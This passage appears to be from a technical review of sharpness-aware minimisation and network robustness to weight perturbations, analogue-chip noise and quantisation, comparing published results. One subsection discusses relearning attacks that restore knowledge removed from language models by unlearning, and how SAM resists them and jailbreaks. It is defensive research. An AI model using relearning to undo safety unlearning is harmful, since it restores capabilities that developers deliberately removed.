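Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared one-step random changes to the weights with one-step changes that follow the gradient. Their ResNet-34 had 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Moving every weight up or down by 0.001 at random changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but using the gradient to choose each direction cut it to 22.2%. When they changed only 100 weights, by up to 1 each, accuracy fell to 0.1% with gradient-based changes and hardly moved with random ones.

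Random weight changes do so little because a random direction almost never lines up with the gradient. Sun and colleagues derive the distribution of how closely the two align. For ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, the loss is on average about 0.02% as steep in a random direction as it is along the gradient. A network's robustness to random noise is therefore no evidence that it can withstand deliberate tampering.

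The study predates SAM but tests a closely related method that penalises the length of the gradient or, on some tasks, trains partly on the loss after an ascent step. Under a one-step weight change of Euclidean length 0.2, ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% with this training and 71.4% without it. At length 0.5, accuracy was 21.4% with it and 13.8% without it.

A one-step attack may be far too weak a test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured sharpness at a radius of 0.1 with one step and with 100, for both SAM networks and ordinarily trained ones. The 100-step search found a rise in loss up to ten times as large as the one-step search did, in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with groups of 1,024 examples. The gap tended to be smaller for smaller groups, but large groups are the more realistic test because a real weight change is the same for every input.

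They also measured sharpness on groups of 128 examples and found that SAM networks were flatter than ordinary networks trained with the same batch size. However, flatter networks were not always more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a SAM network trained with batches of 1,024 was flatter than an ordinary network trained with batches of 128, but had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17%).

Zhang and colleagues provide a direct comparison under a longer attack. Their search makes a full pass through a dataset, takes one ascent step per batch and projects the change back inside the limit. For the SAM comparison, they used their own earlier method with the setting that makes it equivalent to SAM, but allowed per-weight limits as well as Euclidean ones and a delayed start. The scores below are accuracy for CIFAR-10, mean average precision for the photograph collection PASCAL VOC and BLEU for translation,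 before and after the attack:

| Task and per-weight limit | Ordinary training | SAM-style training | Zhang and colleagues' multi-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.00002 | 94.5 → 92.7 | 96.2 → 95.8 | 96.3 → 95.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, 0.0001 | 74.9 → 43.6 | 75.1 → 63.8 | 75.8 → 64.8 |
| English–Vietnamese, 0.0005 | 30.6 → 6.7 | 30.7 → 27.9 | 31.1 → 28.6 |
| German–English, 0.0005 | 35.3 → 24.9 | 35.5 → 30.1 | 35.9 → 31.6 |

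SAM-style training reduced the drop on all four tasks, by about half on German–English and by nearly 90% on English–Vietnamese. Better generalisation cannot explain this, because the ordinary and SAM-style models scored almost the same before the attack on three of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues' multi-step training gave slightly better scores before the attack, but its drops were close to those of SAM-style training except on German–English. These results are good evidence that SAM can protect against small worst-case changes. However, SAM-style training did not converge when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

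The protection may not extend to slightly larger changes. Zhang and colleagues tested their own multi-step training, though not the SAM-style version, under Euclidean limits on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Multi-step training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, limit 0.1 | 82.8 | 94.5 |
| Many steps, limit 0.05 | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| Many steps, limit 0.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 |

At a limit of 0.1, the gain from the training is 11.7 points when measured with the one-step attack but only 0.2 points with the longer attack, so testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated the protection.

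Even the longer search may miss the worst changes. Zhang and colleagues cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 12.8% by changing at most 100 weights by at most 0.0005 each. Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.005, so it also falls within a Euclidean limit of 0.02. Yet their search under that limit left accuracy at 94.0%. Either the search missed a far more harmful change within its limit, or the reported limits are not comparable. Even when accuracy stays high after one attack, a better attack might succeed.

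Bit errors need separate tests because the number format determines how far an error moves a weight. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) examines networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so every error moves a weight by 2. If 1% of a million such weights flip, the total change has a Euclidean norm of 200, thousands of times SAM's usual radius. The training method flips each weight at random during the forward pass, with a probability between 1% and 20%, so that the network adapts to the errors. This work also predates SAM and so does not compare against it.

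### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. Relearning is fine-tuning that brings it back, often quickly. Relearning can be seen as a many-step attack on the weights, except that the attacker lowers the loss on the removed material and has no fixed limit on how far the weights can move.

SAM suits this problem because its ascent step can imitate relearning. If unlearning works by raising the loss on the removed material, the most harmful weight change for that objective is the one that lowers this loss fastest, which is also the first step of relearning. SAM then trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed after such a step.

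Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM and other methods of smoothing the loss surface to unlearning in language models. They report that smoothing made unlearning significantly more robust, and that SAM was particularly effective against relearning. It also helped against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), which suggests that SAM changed more than the model's response to small weight changes. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, using SAM to remove hallucinations (false statements about an image) in a way meant to withstand relearning.

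Resistance to a given amount of fine-tuning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Suppose one weight has to move 0.1 to restore it, and the slope of the loss along the way is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes 10 steps. If SAM reduces the slope to 0.1 over the first 0.05, that half takes 50 steps instead of 5, and the knowledge returns after 55 steps in total. With AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient size, relearning might take about 10 steps with or without SAM.

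In a real model, SAM might also change which direction restores the knowledge, or how far the weights have to move, and either change could give more lasting protection. Researchers would have to fine-tune for longer, at several learning rates and with more than one optimiser, to distinguish these effects from a mere delay.

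## Experiments with Gaussian weight noise and simulated analogue chips

In tests on image classifiers, SAM helps against analogue-chip noise, even though that noise is much larger in norm than SAM's ascent step and unrelated to the gradient. It beats noise-injection training when the noise is weak but falls well behind when the noise is strong.

### SAM and noise injection as the noise grows

Jacobson and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with SGD, with SAM at four radii, and with noise injection at six strengths. They then added fresh Gaussian noise to the trained weights and measured test accuracy.

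The noise in each filter scales with the filter's largest weight, so σ = 0.05 means a standard deviation of 5% of that weight. (The paper's printed formula scales the variance instead, but its text describes the noise as a fixed fraction of the weight, which is correct only if the standard deviation scales.) If the largest weight is four times the size of a typical one, this noise changes a typical weight by about 20%.

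The noisy accuracies below are percentages, averaged over ten draws of the noise and three trained networks. "Best" means the radius or training noise that gave the highest accuracy at that level of test noise.

| Training | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 77.24 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| Best SAM | 79.12 | 76.82 | 66.51 | 53.61 |
| Best noise injection | 77.65 | 76.26 | 71.04 | 61.36 |
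| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 71.04 | 66.98 | 50.85 | 19.02 |

SAM led noise injection by 1.5 points at the weakest noise level and trailed it by 7.8 points at the strongest. Both gaps were larger than the spread between trained networks, which was under one point for both methods at those levels. SAM's lead of 0.6 points at σ = 0.03 was within the spread. With a radius of 0.8, SAM did worse than SGD at every noise level.

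The standard deviation across noise draws suggests how much individual chips would differ. At σ = 0.03, SAM reduced it from 3.1 points to 1.1. At σ = 0.05, it was 2.3 points for SGD, 2.6 for the best SAM networks and 0.9 for the best noise-trained ones. These results only partly support the idea that SAM might prevent the worst cases by lowering the largest eigenvalues.

### How much of SAM's lead is robustness

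At σ = 0.02, SAM beats noise injection because its clean accuracy is higher. The best SAM network fell from 80.27% to 79.12%, a drop of 1.15 points, and the best noise-trained network fell from 78.69% to 77.65%, a drop of 1.04. Both drops are roughly half of SGD's 2.07 points.

At σ = 0.05, accuracy fell by 23.1 points with SGD, 13.8 with SAM and 7.0 with noise injection. SAM's clean accuracy was only one point above SGD's, so nearly all of its ten-point advantage over SGD under this noise comes from robustness. These drops are approximate because Jacobson and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy under the test noise, so the clean and noisy figures may come from different epochs.

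Noise injection can trade clean accuracy for robustness. Raising the training noise from 0.05 to 0.08 lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raised accuracy at σ = 0.07 by 4.8 points. Jacobson and colleagues' plots show no such trade-off for SAM. The SAM networks with the highest clean accuracy also tended to have the highest accuracy under noise, and larger radii eventually lowered both.

### Other networks, noise and images

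The pattern held for all seven ResNets and WideResNets tested. SAM led by 1.4 to 2.3 points at σ = 0.02, while noise injection led by 5.1 to 11.5 points at σ = 0.07.

Jacobson and colleagues checked whether noise injection outperformed SAM because it trained on the same Gaussian distribution used in the test. They tested the networks with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and produces more extreme values. Networks trained on Gaussian noise still beat SAM by 4.1 and 5.8 points at the two highest noise levels. Training on Laplace noise instead added less than 0.4 points. SAM was ahead at a standard deviation of about 0.028 and behind at about 0.042, which suggests that the two methods perform equally well somewhere between those levels.

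SAM's advantage under weak noise is less certain on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs. At σ = 0.02, SAM with ρ = 0.4 reached 64.9% accuracy and the best noise-trained network 64.2%, but accuracy varied by 3.3 points among the SAM networks. At σ = 0.05, the same SAM networks reached 11.2%, compared with 54.3% for noise injection. The results cover only ρ = 0.4 and 0.5, and a smaller value might have avoided the collapse.

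### Training with more noise than the chip will have

Earlier work on analogue hardware assumed that the training noise should match the noise expected on the chip. Jacobson and colleagues found that stronger training noise usually did better. On Tiny-ImageNet, σ = 0.08 was the best of the constant training levels for every test level. The table gives accuracy under the test noise, in per cent, on the training images and on the test images:

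| Test noise | Matched training noise: training images | Matched: test images | Training noise 0.08: training images | Training noise 0.08: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.9 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 64.2 |
| 0.03 | 98.6 | 60.1 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.04 | 94.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 59.0 |
| 0.05 | 78.8 | 48.5 | 68.5 | 54.3 |

The stronger noise made the networks worse on the training images but better on the test images. As in Han and colleagues' experiments, strong noise probably kept the networks from memorising particular images. The result agrees with the loose PAC-Bayes bound derived earlier.

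The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller. Compared with matched noise, the best level of stronger training noise added 0.01 points at σ = 0.02, 0.4 at 0.03, 0.6 at 0.05 and 2.0 at 0.07. Picking the best of several levels on the test images would produce a small gain by chance, so only the 2.0-point gain is meaningful. Training noise weaker than the test noise never beat matched noise.

### Why a large radius stalls training

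The best SAM radius on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 at every level of test noise. If SAM behaved like noise injection, stronger test noise would require a larger radius.

Jacobson and colleagues traced the problem to SAM's update gradients. With SGD, the gradient grows in the early epochs as the weights enter a steep valley, then shrinks as they settle. SAM and noise injection both make the update gradient smaller throughout training, but SAM does so far more. The loss rises more after SAM's short ascent step than after a much longer random one, so SAM sooner reaches the flat regions where training stalls. The damage is greatest early in training, when the learning rate is highest and the weights should be moving furthest.

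SAM's objective can be lower for a network that has learned nothing than for a well-trained one. Suppose one network gives each of 100 classes the same probability, for a loss of about 4.6, and small weight changes hardly affect that loss. A well-trained network is at a minimum with a loss of 0.1 and a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 100. The worst loss within ρ of that minimum is 0.1 + 50ρ², which reaches 4.6 at ρ = 0.3. At any larger radius, SAM's objective is lower for the first network.

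Noise injection can use far longer perturbations before training stalls, because most random directions are fairly flat.

### Noisy accuracy can peak before training ends

With SGD, clean accuracy rises until the end of training, but accuracy under noise of σ = 0.05 peaks earlier and then declines. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the decline to the weights moving into a sharper minimum as they fit the training images more closely. With SAM, the peak comes later and higher as the radius grows, up to a critical radius beyond which it comes earlier and lower. With strong noise injection, accuracy under noise rises until training converges and then stays level.

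Their explanation is based on the angle between the ordinary gradient and the gradient at the perturbed weights. Under noise injection, the two gradients are almost perpendicular by the end of training, so the updates no longer follow the ordinary gradient. Under SAM, the gradients stay partly aligned, so further training keeps moving the weights towards the kind of minimum SGD finds, though more slowly.

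SAM's scores in these experiments therefore depend on stopping training at the right epoch, which Jacobson and colleagues chose using the test images. In practice, an engineer would have to choose it by simulating the chip's noise on separate held-out images. This requires a noise model, even though SAM's updates do not.

### Perturbations that grow during training

Since large perturbations do most harm in the early epochs, Jacobson and colleagues tried starting from zero and increasing them. Their "quadratic" schedule sets the variance of the training noise at step t to

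σₜ² = σ_max² (t/T)²

until step T, and keeps it constant afterwards. The standard deviation therefore rises in a straight line. A "linear" schedule raises the variance in a straight line instead, and SAM's radius follows schedules of the same two types. The quadratic schedule did better in most cases:

| Training | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, constant | 79.12 | 76.82 | 66.51 | 53.61 |
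| SAM, quadratic | 79.49 | 77.13 | 68.11 | 60.24 |
| Noise injection, constant | 77.65 | 76.26 | 71.04 | 61.36 |
| Noise injection, quadratic | 78.26 | 77.00 | 72.43 | 65.27 |

The gains are largest under strong noise. At σ = 0.07, the best SAM schedule raised the radius to 1.0 over the first quarter of training, although a constant radius of 0.8 had been disastrous. The best noise schedule reached σ = 0.1 a little over halfway through. (An appendix gives 65.57% for that schedule, 0.3 points more than the main results.)

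Jacobson and colleagues chose each schedule from a grid of nine by its accuracy on the test images, which favours the schedules over constant perturbations. But this selection cannot explain SAM's gain at σ = 0.07, since even the worst of its nine schedules reached 56.97%. One of the nine noise schedules did worse than constant noise.

The schedules also helped networks fit the training images. On Tiny-ImageNet with test noise of σ = 0.05, SAM's accuracy on the training images rose from 12.8% with a constant radius of 0.4 to 51.6% with a rising radius, which supports the view that the constant radius had stalled training. The size of the gain depended on the network's design. At σ = 0.07, schedules improved the accuracy of both SAM and noise injection by about five points on ResNet-50 and PyramidNet-50, but by only 1.0 to 1.5 points on a WideResNet. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the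 wide network's loss surface is already smoother.

### Simulated flash and resistive memory

Real memory cells do not produce simple Gaussian noise, since their errors depend on the value stored. Jacobson and colleagues therefore ran their CIFAR-100 networks in CrossSim, an open-source simulator of analogue chips, using the programming errors of two kinds of memory. One was SONOS, a form of flash memory, and the other was resistive memory (RRAM), whose errors were about ten times as large. Accuracies are in per cent:

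| Training | SONOS | RRAM |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.31 | 65.61 |
| SAM, best constant radius | 80.28 | 68.42 |
| SAM, quadratic schedule | 80.84 | 66.16 |
| Noise injection, best constant strength | 78.95 | 73.96 |
| Noise injection, quadratic schedule | 78.89 | 74.33 |

SAM is best on SONOS and noise injection is best on RRAM, as the Gaussian tests would suggest. But SONOS barely tests robustness, because SGD's accuracy there is the same as its clean accuracy, 79.31%. SAM's lead of about one point on SONOS comes from its higher clean accuracy.

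RRAM is the more informative test. SGD fell 13.7 points below its clean accuracy, SAM with ρ = 0.3 fell 12.2, and noise injection with σ = 0.05 fell 4.7. SAM also protects less here than we would expect from the Gaussian tests. SGD's accuracy on RRAM is between its accuracies under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05. At those two noise levels, SAM with ρ = 0.3 gained 4.9 and 10.3 points over SGD, but on RRAM it gained only 2.5. Noise injection with σ = 0.05 gained 8.4 points over SGD on RRAM, which is within the range of its gains in the Gaussian tests.

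The paper's summary is more favourable than its results. It describes both methods as more robust than SGD on the simulated hardware, but every noise-trained network scored below SGD on SONOS. It also reports that the quadratic schedule brought a further improvement on both memories, but for SAM on RRAM, accuracy fell from 68.42% to 66.16% with the schedule. That fall may be due to chance, since the scheduled networks differed from one another by 2.6 points. For noise injection on RRAM, the schedule's gain was only 0.4 points.

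### SAMSON

SAM's usual perturbation ignores the size of the weights, whereas chip noise usually depends on it. Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022), in *SAMSON*, adapted the ascent step with this in mind. Their rule moves a weight wᵢ with gradient gᵢ in proportion to

(wᵢ/‖w‖ₚ)² gᵢ

where ‖w‖ₚ is either the length of the layer's weight vector or the size of its largest weight. Henwood, Torcato Mordido and colleagues (2024) presented the method at the Asilomar conference, under the title *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Scaled by Outlier Normalization for Robust DNNs*.

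ASAM, the earlier adaptive method, uses wᵢ² gᵢ without the division. Suppose two weights of 0.1 have the same gradient, but the largest weight is 0.1 in the first one's layer and 0.2 in the second's. ASAM moves both weights equally far. SAMSON moves the first four times as far as the second because it takes into account how large each weight is relative to the largest in its layer.

Because of this division, SAMSON loses ASAM's insensitivity to the rescaling of whole layers. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², each weight is a layer of its own, so wᵢ/‖w‖ₚ is always 1 or −1. SAMSON then becomes ordinary SAM, and its measure of sharpness again depends on the relative sizes of a and b, even when their product is fixed.

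Mordido and colleagues tested robustness by multiplying each weight by a random number with mean 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4. Large weights therefore received more noise than small ones in the same filter, unlike in Jacobson and colleagues' tests. They used a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet. After applying the noise, they recalibrated every network's batch normalisation layers.

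Their plots show SAMSON generally ahead, followed by ASAM, SAM and SGD. The differences were small on ImageNet, where every method started from the same trained network and ran for only ten epochs. SAMSON also tended to have the highest clean accuracy, beating SAM by 0.8 to 2.9 points on five CIFAR-100 networks.

The most robust networks combined sharpness-aware training with tight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range such as −0.2 to 0.2. Clipping lowered clean accuracy. The noise in this test is proportional to each weight, so shrinking the weights does not reduce the relative noise. Clipping probably helps here by spreading the network's function over more weights.

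SAMSON also beat noise injection in many of these tests, but the comparison was uneven. Mordido and colleagues tuned the radius of each sharpness-aware method, while for noise injection they tuned only the clipping and fixed the training noise at 3.8% of each layer's largest weight, a figure based on measurements of real devices. Jacobson and colleagues needed training noise of about twice that fraction for their strongest test noise, although they measured it against the largest weight in each filter. Stronger training noise might therefore have closed the gap.

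Mordido and colleagues found that sharpness, measured on small groups of examples with SAMSON's scaling, correlated strongly with the drop in accuracy under noise within each training recipe. They judged this from plots and gave no coefficients in the text. ASAM's measure correlated nearly as well, SAM's somewhat less well, and the measure that Keskar and colleagues used correlated least.

They also simulated phase-change memory with an IBM toolkit based on measurements of a million devices. One year after programming, a ResNet-18 trained with any of the sharpness-aware methods was more accurate on ImageNet than one trained with SGD, and SAMSON kept the most accuracy. All the networks used clipping. The test did not include noise injection, so it shows an advantage only over SGD.

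### Device-aware training

*DAT* (Park, Jeon and Cho, 2023) combines SAM's uphill step with a statistical description of a particular resistive-memory device. Neighbouring cells on a chip may have similar errors, so some combinations of weight changes are more likely than others. A covariance matrix records these correlations, but using it takes more computing resources as the number of weights grows, so the method keeps only the matrix's ten main directions.

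Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Draw a random noise vector η from the main directions.
3. Project g onto η, which gives ε = (g·η/‖η‖²) η.
4. Move the weights by a multiple of ε and compute the gradient there.
5. Use this second gradient to update the original weights.

The projection makes the perturbation ε point in the direction that increases the loss, whichever way η pointed. The method therefore trains only against likely errors that increase the loss, whereas noise injection trains against errors in both directions. The length of ε depends on the gradient's component along η, so ε shrinks as training converges.

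Park and colleagues compared this version, DAT-Fast, with SGD. Accuracies are in per cent, without and with simulated noise:

| Network and data | SGD | SGD with batch normalisation | DAT-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 87.6 → 74.9 | 90.2 → 83.7 | 90.5 → 86.4 |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 60.8 → 42.5 | 66.4 → 61.3 | 66.5 → 65.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 → 87.3 | 95.3 → 89.6 | 95.2 → 93.0 |
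| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.1 → 43.4 | 77.6 → 70.8 | 77.7 → 75.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 38.2% is a relative improvement over SGD without batch normalisation, and batch normalisation alone accounts for most of it. Compared with SGD with batch normalisation, the method improved accuracy under noise by 2.7 to 4.8 points and hardly changed clean accuracy, so the improvement is in robustness.

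Two choices limit what the result shows about SAM. Park and colleagues added noise only to the last layer, which leaves most of the network undisturbed. They also did not test plain SAM or uncorrelated noise, so the benefit could come from the uphill step, the device's noise profile or simply training with perturbed weights.

### How hardware-aware training uses noise

Engineers preparing networks for analogue chips mostly rely on injecting noise during training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls noisy training a fundamental tool for these chips and extends it to noise that changes over time, for instance with temperature.

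Standard noise training needs a noise model simple enough to differentiate, but the noise in real chips is more complicated. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulate the detailed noise when computing the network's output but leave it out when computing the gradient, so they don't need to differentiate it. This raised image-classification accuracy by up to 5.3% over standard noise training.

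In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) apply noise injection to language models with one billion and nearly four billion weights. The standard deviation of the noise is 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each channel, the group of weights that feeds one output. They too compute the gradient with noise-free weights. They train by distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities, using 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the original model generated. In tests with simulated chip noise, this training recovered about half of the lost benchmark performance.

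Büchel and colleagues found that clipping the weights improved robustness more than injecting noise did, and that combining the two worked best. Clipping helps because a chip has to fit the largest weight into its range of conductances. If a typical weight is 0.05, the largest is 0.5 and the noise is 3% of the largest, then the noise is 0.015, or 30% of a typical weight. Clipping all weights to 0.15 reduces the noise to 0.0045, or 9% of a typical weight. SAM does not directly limit the largest weight, so it lacks this protection.

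The damage noise training does under weak noise, visible on SONOS, also appears in recent work on transformers. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with training noise equal to the test noise. At their weakest level, σ = 0.05, ordinary noise training lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.0%. At σ = 0.20 it raised accuracy from 2.1% to 58.9%. (They add the noise to the stored bits of 8-bit weights, so these values of σ are not comparable with Jacobson and colleagues'.)

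Yao and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy under weak noise by using a noise-free copy of the network as a teacher. The noisy network learns both the correct labels and the teacher's attention, which determines how much each part of an image draws on the others. Adding this to ordinary noise training raised accuracy to 87.2% at σ = 0.05 and 66.1% at σ = 0.20. Yao and colleagues compare their method with other forms of noise training, and Büchel and colleagues compare theirs mainly with quantisation methods. Neither comparison includes SAM, even though SAM's best results on image classifiers came under weak noise.

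## Experiments that combine sharpness-aware training with quantisation

Researchers have combined SAM with rounding in two ways. Some train the network with SAM at full precision and round its weights afterwards. Others use SAM during quantisation-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded weights at every step. Only the first method directly tests whether SAM makes a network tolerate rounding. In the second, the network adapts to rounding during training, so higher accuracy may come from SAM's usual gain in generalisation.

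### Training through a rounding step

Uniform rounding with a step of 0.1 turns a stored weight of 0.52 into 0.5. Suppose the loss is ½(q − 0.3)², where q is the rounded weight. The gradient with respect to q is 0.2, so lowering q would reduce the loss. But every stored value between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5, so a small change in the stored weight has no effect on the loss. The gradient with respect to the stored weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot move it.

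The straight-through gradient avoids this by treating rounding as if any change in the stored weight changed q by the same amount. Training computes the gradient at q and applies it to the stored weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, four updates move the stored weight from 0.52 to 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and then 0.44. The first three leave q at 0.5, and the fourth moves it to 0.4.

In *Sharpness-Aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Cai and Zhuang (2021) use a learned clipping level for each layer and limit the layer's weights to between plus and minus that level. With a clipping level of 0.9, the allowed values are 0.12 apart at four bits and 0.6 apart at two bits, where the only values are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Liu, Cai and Zhuang also round the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so their results combine the effects of weight perturbation and activation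 error.

### Training with SAM and rounding afterwards

Plain rounding does enough damage at 4 bits to make a good test of SAM. Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces*, rounded ordinarily trained ResNets with one step size per layer, leaving the first and last layers alone. Clean accuracy is in per cent and the drops are in percentage points:

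| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Drop at 6 bits | Drop at 5 bits | Drop at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.75 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.57 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 7.84 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.58 | 1.54 | 11.71 | 68.79 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.81 | 2.08 | 22.17 | 76.68 |

On CIFAR-10, each bit removed multiplies the accuracy drop by four to five, which is consistent with the rounding formula if accuracy falls in proportion to the rise in loss. On ImageNet, going from 6 bits to 5 multiplies the drop by eight to eleven, so curvature at the trained weights may predict the drop poorly there even before accuracy collapses.

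A direct test would repeat these measurements on networks trained with SAM. Protsenko and colleagues did not include any. Liu and colleagues came closer with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They trained one copy with SGD and another with SAM, then gave each 90 epochs of quantisation-aware training with SGD. Accuracies are in per cent:

| First stage | Full precision | After 4-bit training | After 2-bit training |
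|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 70.7 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| SAM | 70.9 | 71.1 | 67.4 |

At 2 bits, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the SGD network and 3.5 for the SAM network, so starting with SAM did not reduce the drop. But the 90 epochs of further training could have undone any flatness gained in the first stage. The experiment shows that SAM was a poor preparation for quantisation-aware training, but not how the two networks would have compared after rounding alone.

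In *Train Flat, Then Compress*, Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT with Adam or with SAM at ρ = 0.05, then rounded its weights to 8-bit integers without retraining. They report that SAM models kept higher accuracy than Adam models at the same level of compression. But the SAM models already scored higher before compression on seven of the nine tasks, by up to 0.8 points, so a higher score after rounding need not mean a smaller drop. Rounding to 8 bits is also a mild test. Geetika and colleagues rounded a small generative model to 4 bits and found that SAM reduced the damage under AdamW but not under SGD.

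### How rounding can erase the ascent step

Liu and colleagues treat rounding and SAM as two perturbations of the same weights. Rounding adds an error ε_q = Q(w) − w, where Q(w) is the rounded weight, and SAM adds an ascent step ε_s. Training then minimises L(w + ε_q + ε_s). Their method, Sharpness-Aware Quantization (SAQ), has three versions, which differ in how the two perturbations depend on each other:

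- Case 1 computes the ascent step from the gradient with respect to the stored weights and adds it to the rounded weights. Clipped weights have a gradient of zero, so the ascent step does not move them, even though their rounded values affect the loss.
- Case 2 adds the ascent step to the stored weights and then rounds the result.
- Case 3 rounds first, computes the ascent step from the gradient with respect to the rounded weights, and adds it to them.

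In Case 2, rounding can remove the perturbation altogether. In the example above, the loss increases with the weight, so an ascent step of 0.01 moves the stored weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both values round to 0.5, so the gradient is 0.2 with or without the step, and SAM has no effect. In Case 3, the ascent step moves the rounded weight from 0.50 to 0.51, where the gradient is 0.21.

Rounding can also enlarge the ascent step. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, moving a stored weight from 0.545 to 0.555 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, ten times the intended change. Suppose a network has a million weights, spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, and an ascent step of length 0.05 moves each by 0.00005. About 500 of them cross a threshold and jump by 0.1, so the perturbation of the rounded weights has a length of about 2.2 instead of 0.05. It still points roughly in a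 direction that increases the loss, which may be why Case 2 does better than SGD in practice.

The three cases gave these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the full-precision network reached 76.8%:

| Training | Accuracy at 4 bits (%) | Largest eigenvalue at 4 bits | Accuracy at 2 bits (%) | Largest eigenvalue at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Case 1 | 77.3 | 6.6 | 74.3 | 12.6 |
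| Case 2 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 74.2 | 24.4 |
| Case 3 | 77.6 | 6.3 | 74.5 | 9.5 |

Case 3 was the most accurate and had the lowest curvature at both precisions, so Liu and colleagues used it for their other experiments. It also improved the accuracy of vision transformers, which they trained with AdamW. At 4 bits, ViT-B/16 reached 79.2% with SAQ and 78.0% without it. Three other gains were smaller, between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

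The best radii were between 0.30 and 0.95 for the ResNets and 0.01 for the transformers. To save time, SAQ computes SAM's gradient only at every fourth step and reuses part of it in between. With this shortcut, training a 4-bit ResNet-34 was about 11% slower than with SGD, and accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full version's.

### Whether SAQ improves robustness or generalisation

SAQ probably improves accuracy mostly through better generalisation. With SGD, ResNet-50 lost 0.3 points from its full-precision accuracy at 4 bits and 2.9 points at 2 bits, so SAQ should help more at 2 bits if it works mainly by reducing the damage from rounding. Instead, it gained 1.1 points at 4 bits and only 0.6 at 2 bits. Liu and colleagues suggest that coarse rounding roughens the loss surface and makes it harder to smooth, which could also explain the smaller gain at 2 bits.

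The drop is hard to interpret in any case, because the 4-bit ResNet-18 trained with SGD had 90 more epochs of training than the full-precision network it started from. It was 0.4 points more accurate than that network, so there was no drop for SAQ to reduce.

SAM may not account for all of SAQ's gain. SAQ updates the weights with the sum of two gradients, one computed at the rounded weights and one computed after the ascent step. On ResNet-18, training with SAM's gradient alone scored 0.2 points higher than SGD at both precisions, while training with the sum scored 0.5 points higher. The sum of two similar gradients is almost twice as long as either one, so larger updates could explain part of the difference unless the learning rate was lowered to match.

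SAQ seems to make the finished networks less sensitive to further weight changes. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss of rounded ResNet-18 and ViT-B/32 networks along two random directions in weight space, and found it smoother and flatter after SAQ than after ordinary training. Together with the low eigenvalues, this suggests that a 4-bit network would withstand some noise on top of the rounding. But the plots show only loss, so they don't show how much accuracy the network would keep.

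*Bilateral Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Flatter Minima* (2024) also found that SAM gave higher accuracy than SGD in quantisation-aware training on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and MobileNetV1 with 4-bit weights and activations. The quantised ResNet-18 was even more accurate than its full-precision counterpart, which again suggests a gain in generalisation.

### SQuAT on BERT

*SQuAT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines SAM with learned step size quantisation (LSQ), a form of quantisation-aware training that learns the rounding step size as well as the weights. It adds SAM's ascent step to the rounded weights, as in Case 3 of SAQ.

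Updating weights and step sizes together was unstable and did worse than LSQ on most tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the step sizes could not keep up with SAM's changes to the weights. SQuAT therefore alternates between updating the weights with SAM and updating the step sizes with an ordinary gradient, keeping the other set fixed each time.

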